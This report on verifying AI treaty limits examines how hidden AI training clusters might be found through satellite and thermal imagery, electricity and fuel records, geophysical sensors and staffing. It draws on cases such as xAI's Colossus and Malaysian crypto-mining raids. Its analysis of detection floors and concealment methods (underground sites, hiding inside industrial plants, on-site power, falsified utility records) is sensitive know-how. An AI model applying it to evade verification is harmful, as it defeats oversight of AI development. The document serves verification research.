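The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that even these may look too generic to identify unless an analyst already knows the location. Smaller data centers can occupy part of an existing building and may have none of the usual features.

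For a government, examining the images would be a bigger obstacle than buying them. A Federation of American Scientists report gives commercial prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, covering a country the size of China once would cost about $144 million. Someone would then have to examine all the images, and the report describes automated detection as mostly conceptual so far.

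Some large sites also lack the most useful feature, visible cooling fans. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Even at half a kilowatt per chip, 20,000 of them would draw 10 MW. Analysts can still recognize the design because Amazon has built it many times, but that wouldn't help them identify a one-off government building. Epoch AI expects this kind of cooling to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

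### Colossus and Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists examined two large sites, including Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Images of Colossus show a large white-roofed hall, three substations, gas turbines, cooling towers, and air-cooled chillers. The local utility had labeled two of the substations as 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred another 150 MW, which matched what the utility had said it would supply. Epoch AI's cooling method was much less precise, giving a range of 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

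Images of Colossus also revealed a rule violation. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. Counting equipment from above works when people already know about a site and are willing to watch it.

Satellite images of the Ajman site in the United Arab Emirates, which was still under construction, were more reliable than press releases from Khazna, the company building it. Khazna announced 20 data halls of 5 MW each on October 15, 2024, and a free satellite image from the previous day already showed the site's outline and disturbed ground. In April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel appeared to be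 nearing completion only in August.

In May 2024, two fenced construction yards and some storage units were visible at the Ajman site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, builders usually clear the land and lay foundations, then put up steel, roofing and outer walls before installing cooling equipment and substations. A search could therefore detect a large building project early, but the evidence that it is a data center appears near the end of construction.

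Both sites are far above the suspected detection floor. Ajman is planned at 100 MW and Colossus draws about 300 MW, so they don't show what an analyst could detect at 10 MW or below.

### Equipment at 10, 1 and 0.1 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling equipment at three sizes with what a US government survey found on ordinary commercial buildings.

| Facility | Usual cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
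|---|---|---|
| 10 MW (10,000 H100s) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters, 3% of the rest |
| 1 MW (1,000 H100s) | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 0.1 MW (100 H100s) | Packaged air conditioning or small outdoor condensers | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

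A 10 MW facility fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a group of cooling towers next to such a small building would be unusual, but that a 0.1 MW site's equipment would look like that of a shop or office.

The survey supports the conclusion about 0.1 MW better than the one about 10 MW. It found cooling towers on 3% of smaller buildings and central chillers on 3% of buildings generally. In a country with five million commercial buildings, 3% would be 150,000. The type of equipment alone therefore doesn't make a 10 MW site stand out much more than a 1 MW site. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument depends on the amount of cooling relative to the size of the building, which the survey figures don't include.

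The ratio of cooling capacity to floor area looks promising as a way to detect hidden data centers. A common rule of thumb is roughly 100 watts of cooling per square meter of ordinary commercial floor. A 10 MW data center in 2,000 square meters needs 5,000 watts per square meter, or 50 times as much. An analyst could estimate cooling capacity from the fans, measure the floor area, and flag buildings with far too much cooling for their size. Factories and cold stores would cause some false alarms.

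The ratio is less useful for a facility that occupies only part of a building, as many company server rooms do. By the same rule of thumb, a building of 10,000 square meters normally has 1 MW of cooling, and one of 1,000 square meters has 0.1 MW. A server room drawing 0.1 MW would add only 10% to the larger building's cooling. An analyst who didn't know how the building was used probably wouldn't notice the increase.

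A 10 MW site may also have little visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's estimate for the Omaha building works out to 15 MW per fan, so one fan of that size could cool the site, though the operator would probably install spares or use several smaller fans. At 1 MW, a single chiller might be enough, since 1 MW is about 284 tons of cooling and Koopmanschap and Barten describe these units as supplying a few hundred tons each.

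Sharper images help only if a site has something distinctive to show. In the free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, each pixel covers 10 by 10 meters, so a building of 2,000 square meters takes up about 20 pixels. The shipping container that could hold a 0.1 MW site takes up less than one. Images with 30-centimeter pixels would show the container clearly, but its air conditioner would look ordinary. Aircraft and drones can capture details of a few centimeters and the sides of buildings, but Koopmanschap and Barten think aerial images have the same problem at small sizes. A state can also refuse aircraft and drones access to its airspace.

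Newer chips do more computing per watt, so cooling equipment and heat reveal less about a site. With the chips projected for Google's fifth Omaha building and a building overhead of 1.2, a 1 MW site could hold about 4,200 H100-equivalents and a 0.1 MW site about 420. In 100 days, the larger site could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run and the smaller one a 10^24 FLOP run. Air conditioning suitable for a shop could therefore be enough to cool the chips for a run that MIRI wants to prohibit.

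### What Clymer's classifier can support

The 10 MW detection floor is based on Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier, which found every larger site in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and one was a small university cluster.

The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The results would look the same whether the classifier began to fail at 4 MW or at 9 MW, so 10 MW is the top of the gap in the sample and not necessarily the point where detection begins to fail. At 1 kilowatt per H100, the gap runs from 3,200 to 10,000 chips. A site that could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in 100 days needs about 2,900 H100s, slightly fewer than the largest site the classifier missed.

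Four sites are also too few to show that detection fails below 10 MW. A classifier that could recognize half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The misses support the idea that small sites are harder to recognize, since their cooling looks more ordinary, but they don't give a reliable failure rate.

How much the successes prove depends on how many there were, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't report. The table shows the lowest true detection rate consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, if the test sites were a random sample.

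| Sites tested, all found | Lowest detection rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 100 | 97% |

A method that detected all ten of ten test sites could still miss a quarter of all large data centers. The real uncertainty is larger because the test sites were not a random sample of the facilities a verifier might look for. A site can be labeled with its power capacity only if someone already knows about it, and known sites are probably more conspicuous than average.

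Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a false-alarm rate either, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. A classifier that flagged every large building would also find every data center above 10 MW. The result suggests that sites of this size can be recognized in images, but it doesn't measure the smallest size that can be detected.

### What a thermal sensor can see

A data center can't operate without producing heat, which satellites detect through the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) explains that satellite temperature maps describe the surfaces the sensor can see, rather than air temperature.

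Cooling equipment puts most of the heat into the air. An air-cooled chiller blows it out as warm air, which is nearly transparent at the wavelengths thermal sensors use. A cooling tower removes much of the heat by evaporating water, and the moist air it releases may be only slightly warmer than its surroundings. The sensors mostly detect the heat that remains in roofs, pipes, fan housings and transformers. Removing 10 MW entirely by evaporation would take about 350 cubic meters of water a day, so a site with cooling towers might be easier to notice in water records than in a thermal image.

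Public thermal images are also coarse. The thermal sensor on the American satellite Landsat 8 has a resolution of 100 meters, according to *The use of spectral indices in environmental monitoring of smouldering coal-waste dumps* (2026). Each measurement therefore averages the heat over about 10,000 square meters. Processing divides the images into 30-meter squares but can't add detail.

That allows a simple upper bound on the temperature rise. Suppose all the heat from a facility stays within one 100-meter square. The last two columns give the temperature rise for a surface that starts at 27°C and emits radiation perfectly, first if all the heat leaves as radiation from the ground and roofs, and then if only a tenth does.

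| Facility | Extra heat over a 100-meter square | Rise if all of it radiates | Rise if a tenth radiates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1,000 watts per square meter | 100°C | 15°C |
| 1 MW | 100 watts per square meter | 15°C | 1.6°C |
| 0.1 MW | 10 watts per square meter | 1.6°C | 0.2°C |

The table gives only a rough idea of what is possible, because no real site would reach the figures for full radiation and a tenth is only an illustration. Bright midday sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter, and neighboring roofs can differ by several degrees because of their color and material. A 10 MW site might stand out against that background, a 1 MW site would be doubtful, and a 0.1 MW site would not stand out. A site that straddled four squares would be even fainter.

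Night images remove the direct effect of the sun, although roads and walls stay warm for hours after sunset. MODIS, a sensor on NASA's Terra satellite, passes over at about 10:30 each morning and night, according to *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025). But its thermal images have a resolution of about 1,000 meters, so even 10 MW of heat would average just 10 watts per square meter across a pixel. Landsat 9 returns only every 16 days, or about six times during a 100-day run, and clouds block its thermal sensor.

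A widely reported study seems to suggest that satellites already detect data center heat, but the cause of the warming it measured is disputed. Researchers led from the University of Cambridge compared surface temperatures around more than 6,000 data centers between 2004 and 2024 and found an average rise of about 2°C, with effects up to 10 kilometers away (Fortune, 2026). The study had not been peer-reviewed. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry, notes that the study implies the warming comes from cooling systems' waste heat. Andy Masley, who criticized the paper on his blog, thinks the warming almost certainly comes from replacing open land with buildings of any kind.

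A rough calculation supports Masley. Even if a 100 MW site radiated all its heat from the ground, spread over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometers, it would add only 0.3 watts per square meter and warm the surface by about 0.05°C. Most of the 6,000 sites are probably much smaller, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of at most 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. A search based on this kind of warming would flag new warehouses and shopping centers as readily as data centers.

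### Finer thermal images

Commercial thermal satellites are now much sharper. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists. About 800 of its pixels fit into one 100-meter square, so a small object's heat is no longer averaged over the whole square.

Suppose the condensers of a 0.1 MW site fit inside one of these pixels and 1% of their heat leaves as extra radiation. That would add about 80 watts per square meter to the pixel's radiation and make it look roughly 12°C warmer. Landsat would average the same radiation over its larger pixel and show a rise of less than 0.02°C. A finer sensor might therefore detect heat from a site with 100 H100s.

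A thermal sensor that could detect a hidden facility's cooling equipment would also detect the heat from every other air conditioner in the neighborhood. Finer resolution keeps a small source's heat from being averaged across a large pixel, but a warm condenser doesn't show what the machines inside are doing. For example, SatVu has published a 3.5-meter thermal image that shows the cooling systems and substations of a very large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas.

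Timing might help distinguish a data center from an office. An office needs little cooling on a cold winter night, while a training cluster produces about the same heat at all hours. Repeated images taken on winter nights could rule out many offices and hotels. Supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges would remain candidates because they also run their cooling around the clock. Electricity records could show the same pattern even when skies are cloudy.

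Thermal images are more clearly useful for checking whether a known site is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW hall that was due to start up in October 2025. Drone images from March 2026 showed all of its rooftop cooling in place, but SynMax concluded from its thermal review that the hall was not operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so an independent check would be welcome. Ordinary images sometimes show whether a site is running too. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* concludes that one building at an 82 MW site is running because its moving fans leave colored traces in the picture.

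Thermal images can show whether a site is active, but they can also mislead a search. A finished site between training runs would look cold, and an analyst using only thermal images might dismiss it, although its chillers and generators would still be visible in daylight.

### How false alarms limit the search

Suppose an improved classifier that uses both optical and thermal images finds every real site and keeps its error rate at 1%, even for small buildings. It would still produce 10,000 false alarms among a million candidates for a 0.1 MW site, compared with 20 among 2,000 candidates for a 10 MW site.

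If each group contained five real sites, one in five flagged buildings would be a real site among the 10 MW candidates, compared with about one in 2,000 among the 0.1 MW candidates. At MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, inspecting every flagged building would take a little over a year for the 10 MW candidates and about 500 years for the 0.1 MW candidates.

Analysts could review images of the flagged buildings instead of visiting them all. At ten minutes per building, one person could review 10,000 buildings in about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of work. This would probably eliminate most of the false alarms among 10 MW candidates, because the analyst could see a factory's loading docks or notice that there were no generators. At 0.1 MW, the analyst would see only the same ordinary air conditioner that had led the classifier to flag the building. More staff or sharper images wouldn't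 help much, so analysts would need other evidence about the remaining buildings, such as chip purchases.

To cut false alarms among a million buildings to 20, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.002%, or one building in 50,000. Researchers would have to run the classifier on about 150,000 innocent buildings without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

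### A blind search for known small sites

A controlled test could replace the 10 MW estimate with a measured detection floor. Organizers would choose several regions and make a confidential list of the data centers in them, with the power capacity of each. Searchers would receive images of each whole region, but not the addresses or number of sites, and would submit a ranked list of suspected buildings.

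A reasonable design might include 60 sites near each of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 30 MW, since finding all 60 at one size would show a detection rate of at least 95% at that size. The organizers would have many sites to choose from, as Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW, nearly all of them below 10 MW. Most were not built for AI and spread their heat over more floor space than AI facilities do, so the organizers should include as many university and company AI clusters as they can find.

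The regions should also contain hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and bitcoin mines in their normal numbers, and the organizers should count how many of them the searchers flag. One team could use only optical images, another only thermal images, and a third both. Comparing their results would show whether the two methods miss the same sites, in which case combining them would add little.

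If the searchers found nearly all the 3 MW sites with few false alarms, verifiers could reasonably lower the floor to about 3,000 H100s. If the searchers missed many of the 30 MW sites, even the current figure of 10,000 would be too optimistic.

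## What electricity use reveals at each size

A small site's air conditioner may look ordinary from above, but the site's chips still need power day and night. A 10^24 FLOP training run on H100s uses roughly 700,000 kilowatt-hours, assuming 40% utilization and 1 kilowatt per chip. About 65 American homes use that much in a year, based on the average in the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). Spreading the run over a year instead of 100 days lowers the power draw but not the total energy used.

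A verifier with access to a building's electricity meter could therefore estimate an upper limit on the computing done there. Wasil and colleagues propose this method but warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The verifier would also have to know the type of chip, because the same run would take about a quarter of the electricity on the chips projected for Google's fifth Omaha building.

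### Meters, load shapes and substations

The steadiness of a load can reveal more than its size. A shop that draws 100 kilowatts for 12 hours and 20 kilowatts for the other 12 averages 60% of its peak. A training cluster stays near its peak all night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that run around the clock, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

Analysts might be able to tell some of these apart. Cryptocurrency miners often cut their consumption when electricity is expensive, and they are major participants in a Texas program that enlisted up to 1,530 MW of large customers to cut back at peak times. A training run that paused at every price spike would fall behind. Faults could also show up in electricity use, since an interruption idles many chips at once. At the rate Meta saw when it trained Llama 3, a cluster of 290 H100s would have an interruption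 about once a week, but an hourly meter reading might not show it. Both ideas would need testing on real meter data.

Utility records show how a site's power use varies over time, while satellite images can show its grid connection, which at 10 MW and above often includes a substation. This equipment indicates how much power the site could draw, but not how much it uses. Large connections also create paperwork before anyone builds them, while a 0.1 MW customer needs nothing comparable. By the time of the agency's 2024 analysis, Texas had received requests to connect 41,000 MW of new cryptocurrency mining, and planners had approved studies for 9,000 MW of it.

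For large sites, Scher and colleagues rate electricity monitoring as less useful to a government searching its own territory than to one checking on another country. This is surprising, because a government can demand meter data at home but usually can't abroad. The researchers may think that governments have better tools for searching their own territory. They also argue that electricity data are less sensitive than most intelligence, so countries might agree to share them.

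Sharing records helps only if they are accurate. A government that runs a hidden site may also own or regulate the utility, and it could omit the site from the records or list it as a cold store. Foreign analysts would then need stolen records or their own instruments on the grid, and Wasil and colleagues consider both. Analysts could also compare a country's total generation with its declared consumption, much as economists have used Chinese electricity data to question reported growth. But 10 MW is only 0.002% of average American demand, so an omission of that size couldn't be distinguished from ordinary losses in lines and transformers. It would be easier to notice at a single substation, if analysts could get readings there.

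### How many customers look alike

The usual counts of data centers come from Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*. All their ranges are 70% confidence intervals.

| Steady load | Data centers of at least this size worldwide, July 2023 | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 110 to 225 | Aluminum smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines |
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Paper mills, chemical plants, large campuses, cryptocurrency mines |
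| 1 MW | No separate estimate | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Shops with refrigeration, small cold stores, other businesses with equipment running day and night |

For the largest sites, Pilz and Heim added up what big technology companies report, assumed that China has half as many as the large American cloud companies, and checked the result against the industry's electricity use. Their estimate for sites between 10 and 100 MW is rougher. They expect to have missed a significant number of data centers, especially smaller company-owned ones and those in China, where an American verifier would most need an accurate count.

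The total number of data centers above 0.1 MW is no more certain. One directory that Pilz and Heim consulted implies about 5,500 data centers worldwide, and another implies about 21,000.

The counts are also more than three years old, although Koopmanschap and Barten still used them in 2026. Pilz and Heim expected the market to grow by about 10% a year and thought capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year. The number of sites above 10 MW would now be between 460 and 1,800 if it had grown by 10% a year, and between 1,000 and 4,000 if it had grown by 40%.

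Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of millions of American customers with loads like that of a 0.1 MW facility is probably too high. Average American demand is about 450,000 MW, so two million customers drawing a steady 0.1 MW would use 44% of the country's electricity. The number with such a large, steady load is more likely in the hundreds of thousands. Meter data could therefore rule out most commercial buildings, but far too many would remain to inspect. Average demand is enough to supply at most 45,000 customers with a steady 10 MW load, and the real number must be much lower because homes, offices and smaller businesses use much of the power.

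At 10 MW, an investigator with accurate records could list every steady load and ask each customer what it is for. Most loads would have an obvious source, such as a paper mill. Cryptocurrency mines would be harder to rule out, because they are also buildings full of computers. At 1 MW, the investigator would face many more hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, but could still compare each load with the customer's declared business.

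At 0.1 MW, a change in a site's electricity use is more informative than its level. Installing a cluster of 100 H100s in a shop that had averaged 20 kilowatts would raise consumption sixfold within days. In a hospital that already draws 2 MW, the same cluster would add only 5%, which an analyst couldn't confidently distinguish from the effect of a new scanner or a hot month.

### Power made on site

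Investigators can't find a customer record for a site that generates its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider power monitoring easy to defeat at any size, and note that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power may make such sites seem normal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s, so a state with that technology might generate substantial power covertly.

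However, generators also leave traces, because they need fuel deliveries. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours from a liter of fuel, and a large road tanker carries about 30,000 liters, so each full tanker supplies about 120,000 kilowatt-hours.

| Site | Diesel per day | Tanker loads in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 60,000 liters | 200 |
| 1 MW | 6,000 liters | 20 |
| 0.1 MW | 600 liters | 2 |

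Two tankers a day would be conspicuous at a supposed warehouse, but two in 100 days would not. A gas pipeline would replace the trucks, but the gas supplier would have a record of the gas used.

A 10 MW generator at 40% efficiency burns 25 MW of fuel and releases 15 MW of heat through its exhaust and radiators. The chips release another 10 MW, so generating power on site more than doubles the site's heat output. Gas turbines are also visible from above, as they were at Colossus. Solar and wind power produce no exhaust but need space. Pilz and Heim assume that renewables average 33% of their capacity, so a steady 10 MW takes 30 MW of panels or wind turbines, plus storage. The panels for a steady 0.1 MW could fit on a large roof.

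A site next to an existing power plant may still show up in the plant's records. The U.S. Energy Information Administration examined five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where cryptocurrency miners had moved in. The plants' combined generation rose sharply from 2021, and they used a growing share of it on site. Investigators could search generation data for the same pattern elsewhere. But the agency already knew about these mines from press articles and company reports, so the data only confirmed them.

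### Cryptocurrency mining as a test

Efforts to find hidden cryptocurrency mines are the closest real example of a search for undeclared computing. Miners run racks of specialized machines around the clock, often in modest buildings, and some have good reason to avoid attention.

Cryptocurrency mining is legal in the United States and most operators had little to hide, but the government still struggled to count their sites. By February 2024, the Energy Information Administration had identified 137 sites from trade publications, financial reports, news articles, web searches and miners' replies to members of Congress. It knew the capacity of 101, which totaled 10,275 MW, and both the location and capacity of only 52. Koopmanschap and Barten instead attribute the 10,275 MW to all 137 sites.

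The 101 sites average about 102 MW, a thousand times the size of the smallest facilities considered here. Two of the largest, which can each draw up to 500 MW, are on the grounds of a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, which supports the idea of inspecting smelters. The list provides almost no evidence about whether anyone can find small sites.

The agency's list of bitcoin mines also doesn't show how many mines it missed. At 80% utilization, the listed capacity would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year. A separate estimate, based on the American share of world bitcoin mining, ranges from 25 to 91 terawatt-hours. If the high end is right, the list could be missing almost a quarter of the electricity used, but the estimate could also be too low.

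The agency planned to settle the matter with a mandatory survey from February to July 2024 but discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still lists better tracking of cryptocurrency mines as an option for the federal government. Mines are hard to track partly because smaller ones are often exempt from local permits and private contracts with utilities often hide how much electricity larger ones use, according to Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington*. A treaty would have to give inspectors access to those contracts.

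### Malaysia's search

Malaysia offers better evidence about small sites, because police and the state-owned utility, Tenaga Nasional, hunt for cryptocurrency miners who steal power. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones flown over rows of shops to look for unexpected heat, police with handheld sensors that detect irregular power use, and neighbors who complain about noise. According to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025), the utility also uses smart meters and an internal database of suspect premises.

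These methods found many mines. The energy ministry counted 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025 and put the losses at 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion), according to a written reply published by the utility, TNB. The ministry's figures don't separate the finds by detection method, mine size or time in operation, or include an estimate of how many mines went undetected.

The losses, about $80,000 per site, allow a rough estimate of size. At 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Pilz and Heim use for data centers, that would buy about 640,000 kilowatt-hours. A site that ran for a year before it was found would have drawn about 0.07 MW on average, and one that ran for three months about 0.3 MW. A typical discovered site therefore probably drew about 0.1 MW, to within a factor of a few, although some very large mines could distort the average and Malaysian electricity prices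 may differ.

So investigators can find thousands of sites at a size where satellite images and grid connections reveal very little, but they may not find them quickly. By this estimate, the average mine had used nearly as much electricity before investigators found it as a 10^24 FLOP training run on H100s would need. If they took as long to find hidden AI clusters, they would often find them when such a run was almost finished.

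### China's ban

Data collected after China banned bitcoin mining in June 2021 show how indirect evidence can mislead. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of bitcoin mining from the internet locations of miners who work together in pools. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) reports that China's share fell from 34.3% in June to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.3% in September. Miners probably hid behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safe, as the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* relates. They are unlikely to have dismantled and rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity within three months.

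Bitcoin mining continued on a large scale in China despite the 2021 ban. The South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) puts China's share of world bitcoin mining at 14% at the end of October 2025, and the analytics firm CryptoQuant estimated 15 to 20%, according to LexisNexis (2025). Cambridge's central estimate of the power used by bitcoin mining worldwide in January 2024 was 19,000 MW. If that total were still the same, 14% would be about 2,700 MW, enough to run 2.7 million H100s.

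Even so, outsiders can't say where most of it is. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) notes that public data don't break China down by region, though industry sources repeatedly mention Xinjiang. According to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Appears to Have Survived Ban in China* (2022), Cambridge said the underground miners' main methods included using off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

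The surviving 14% is a poor estimate of the share that a determined search would miss, because local officials may know about many of the mines and tolerate them. Analysts can also see the total only because every miner has to send results to a worldwide network. A hidden training run sends nothing to anyone, so foreign analysts might not know it exists.

### Where miners and states differ

Malaysia probably found many miners only because they were stealing electricity. When a miner bypasses the meter, more power flows into a street than its customers pay for, and the utility loses money until it finds the cause. A state project can pay its bills, so its consumption would match its meter and the utility would have no financial reason to investigate.

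Police in Malaysia could also raid a suspicious shop on their own authority, while foreign inspectors would need the host country's consent. Investigators would have longer to follow up a lead on a training cluster, because it loses time whenever it moves, while miners can easily scatter their machines and move them between buildings. On balance, though, the differences make a state project harder to find than miners, so the Malaysian record is best treated as an optimistic estimate of what a similar search would achieve against a state project.

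### A trial on one utility's records

Malaysia could answer some of the remaining questions from files it already has. For each of the 13,827 premises, it could publish the power draw, the lead that exposed the site, and the time between the first theft and the raid.

The files might also help estimate how many sites the search missed. Suppose smart meters found 300 mines in a district, drones independently found 200, and 100 were on both lists. The drones found a third of the mines that the meters had found, so they probably found about a third of all mines, which implies a total of about 600. The two methods together found 400 different mines, so they missed about 200. The real number would be higher if both methods tended to miss the best-hidden mines.

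A utility in a cooperating country could remove the effect of theft by running a blind trial on paying customers. It would give analysts a year of hourly readings from, say, 100,000 commercial customers, without names or addresses. The customers would include known data centers, university clusters and legal cryptocurrency mines between 0.1 and 10 MW, some of which share a meter with a larger building. The analysts would rank customers by how likely they are to be running AI chips. A few of the clusters should start up during the year, on dates known only to the organizers, to test how quickly the analysts notice them.

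The organizers should then repeat the exercise with only the information a foreign government could expect to have, such as satellite images of substations, published generation figures and perhaps readings from a few points on the grid. If the analysts found 1 MW clusters in the first round but missed them in the second, a treaty with a 10^25 FLOP limit would need guaranteed access to meter data and a way to check that the utility had not altered the data.

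## Deliberate concealment, and what staff and informants give away

Most of the evidence about cooling, heat and electricity comes from sites whose owners weren't hiding them. A government willing to falsify utility records would probably hide the building too, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites even at 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a government could build underground, inside a military compound, or within heavy industry. Each choice makes a site harder to recognize from outside, but people still have to build it, run it and decide what to train.

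### What remains visible

Digging a large underground site would produce a lot of rock, and satellites could see the trucks and the growing heap. A 10 MW facility needs about 2,000 square meters of floor. With a five-meter ceiling, its builders would have to remove 10,000 cubic meters of rock, or about 25,000 tonnes, enough to fill some 1,250 large trucks. A 0.1 MW site fits in a shipping container, so digging a chamber for it would produce only about ten truckloads. A site in an existing mine or tunnel might need no digging at all.

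The heat is harder to hide underground. Heat spreads only about three meters into solid rock in 100 days, so nearly all of the 10 MW has to leave in moving air or water. Analysts who suspect a hillside can look for vents, pipes and unusually warm streams. They can't search every hillside in a country this way, and a 0.1 MW site needs no more ventilation than a modest building.

Satellites can photograph a military compound, but fences, guards and generators are normal there. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows less physical access to declared sites that are sensitive for national security, and a government could also cite national security to keep inspectors out of a base. Scher and colleagues accept that foreign intelligence may fail inside military facilities, which is one reason they want to encourage whistleblowers.

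A cluster hidden in a heavy industrial plant adds little to the plant's heat and electricity use. For example, a 10 MW cluster adds only 10% to the power draw of a 100 MW plant. A cluster could also be hidden inside a declared AI data center, where power, cooling and chip deliveries already have an accepted explanation. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest checking that these data centers contain no hidden rooms.

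The draft agreement also makes concealment itself a violation. Borrowing language from a Cold War missile treaty, it has members promise not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede other members' satellites and similar monitoring. If a government covered a construction site after other members asked about it, those members could object without first proving that the site contained chips. But governments also put buildings underground to protect them from bombs, so a government accused of concealment would often have an innocent explanation.

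Inspectors could determine whether a suspected site is training AI by going inside, but governments may be reluctant to request an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections that the host country can't refuse. No country has ever demanded one, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

### What geophysical sensors can confirm

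Sensors near a suspected underground site can detect some of what satellites miss. The *MASINT Primer* (2022), from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, defines geophysical intelligence as collecting physical phenomena from the upper atmosphere to beneath the Earth's crust. For a data center, the useful signals are vibrations from compressors and fans, noise, electromagnetic emissions from the computers, and the slightly weaker gravity above an empty space. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and only *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes this kind of sensing.

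An underground chamber reduces gravity nearby, and the reduction shrinks with the square of the distance. It equals G x M / r^2, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the missing rock and r is the distance from the chamber. For the 10 MW site above, M is 25 million kilograms. The table gives the reduction at different distances, in billionths of normal gravity. Good portable instruments can measure differences of roughly 10 billionths.

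| Distance from the chamber | 10 MW site | 0.1 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| 50 meters | 68 | 0.5 |
| 100 meters | 17 | 0.1 |
| 500 meters | 0.7 | 0.005 |

A surveyor could detect the larger site from directly above it but not from half a kilometer away. The smaller site would be undetectable even from directly above. Covering a country the size of China with one reading every 200 meters would take about 240 million readings, and natural differences in rock density would obscure any signal in most of them.

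*Geophysical MASINT*, an article in the volunteer-written encyclopedia Citizendium, is more optimistic. It says that acoustic, seismic and magnetic sensors have to be fairly close to the target, but that gravity sensors are promising for surveying large areas. That may be true for very large cavities. For sites of the size considered here, an aircraft 500 meters up would measure the same weak signal as the distant surveyor, and it would need permission to fly there.

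Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from machines running underground, but mines, pumping stations and subways also have fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten say geophysical sensing is better suited to confirming a suspected site than to searching for one, and that a determined operator could weaken the vibrations.

Confirming a suspicion can still be valuable. *Indirect Measurement of Underground Facility Expansion/Extent*, by Champion, Dahlke and colleagues, describes a US government project to estimate the size and layout of an underground facility that analysts already suspect, using seismic data, maps of the surface before and after construction, and internet routing data. During the 24-hour wait before a challenge inspection, seismic sensors at the fence might show whether someone was shutting down machinery below, but inspectors would first need a reason to pick that site.

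### How many people know

That reason may come from a person. Some jobs require more people at a larger site and others don't, so the size of the site only partly determines how many people could provide one.

Nobody seems to have published staffing estimates for covert AI projects, so the table relies on rough assumptions. Data centers cost about $10 million per megawatt to build, excluding the chips. If 30% of that pays for labor, at $100,000 per worker per year, each megawatt takes 30 worker-years to build. The last column applies the rate of interruptions that Meta recorded while training Llama 3.

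| H100s | Construction (worker-years) | Interruptions per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 5 |
| 2,900 | 90 | 1.4 |
| 290 | 9 | 0.14 |

Smaller sites need far fewer builders and technicians. Keeping one technician on duty around the clock takes about five people, and a site with 10,000 chips would probably need several on each shift. A site with 290 chips and one interruption a week might need only a visiting technician. Using an existing building with adequate power would also require fewer builders than the table shows.

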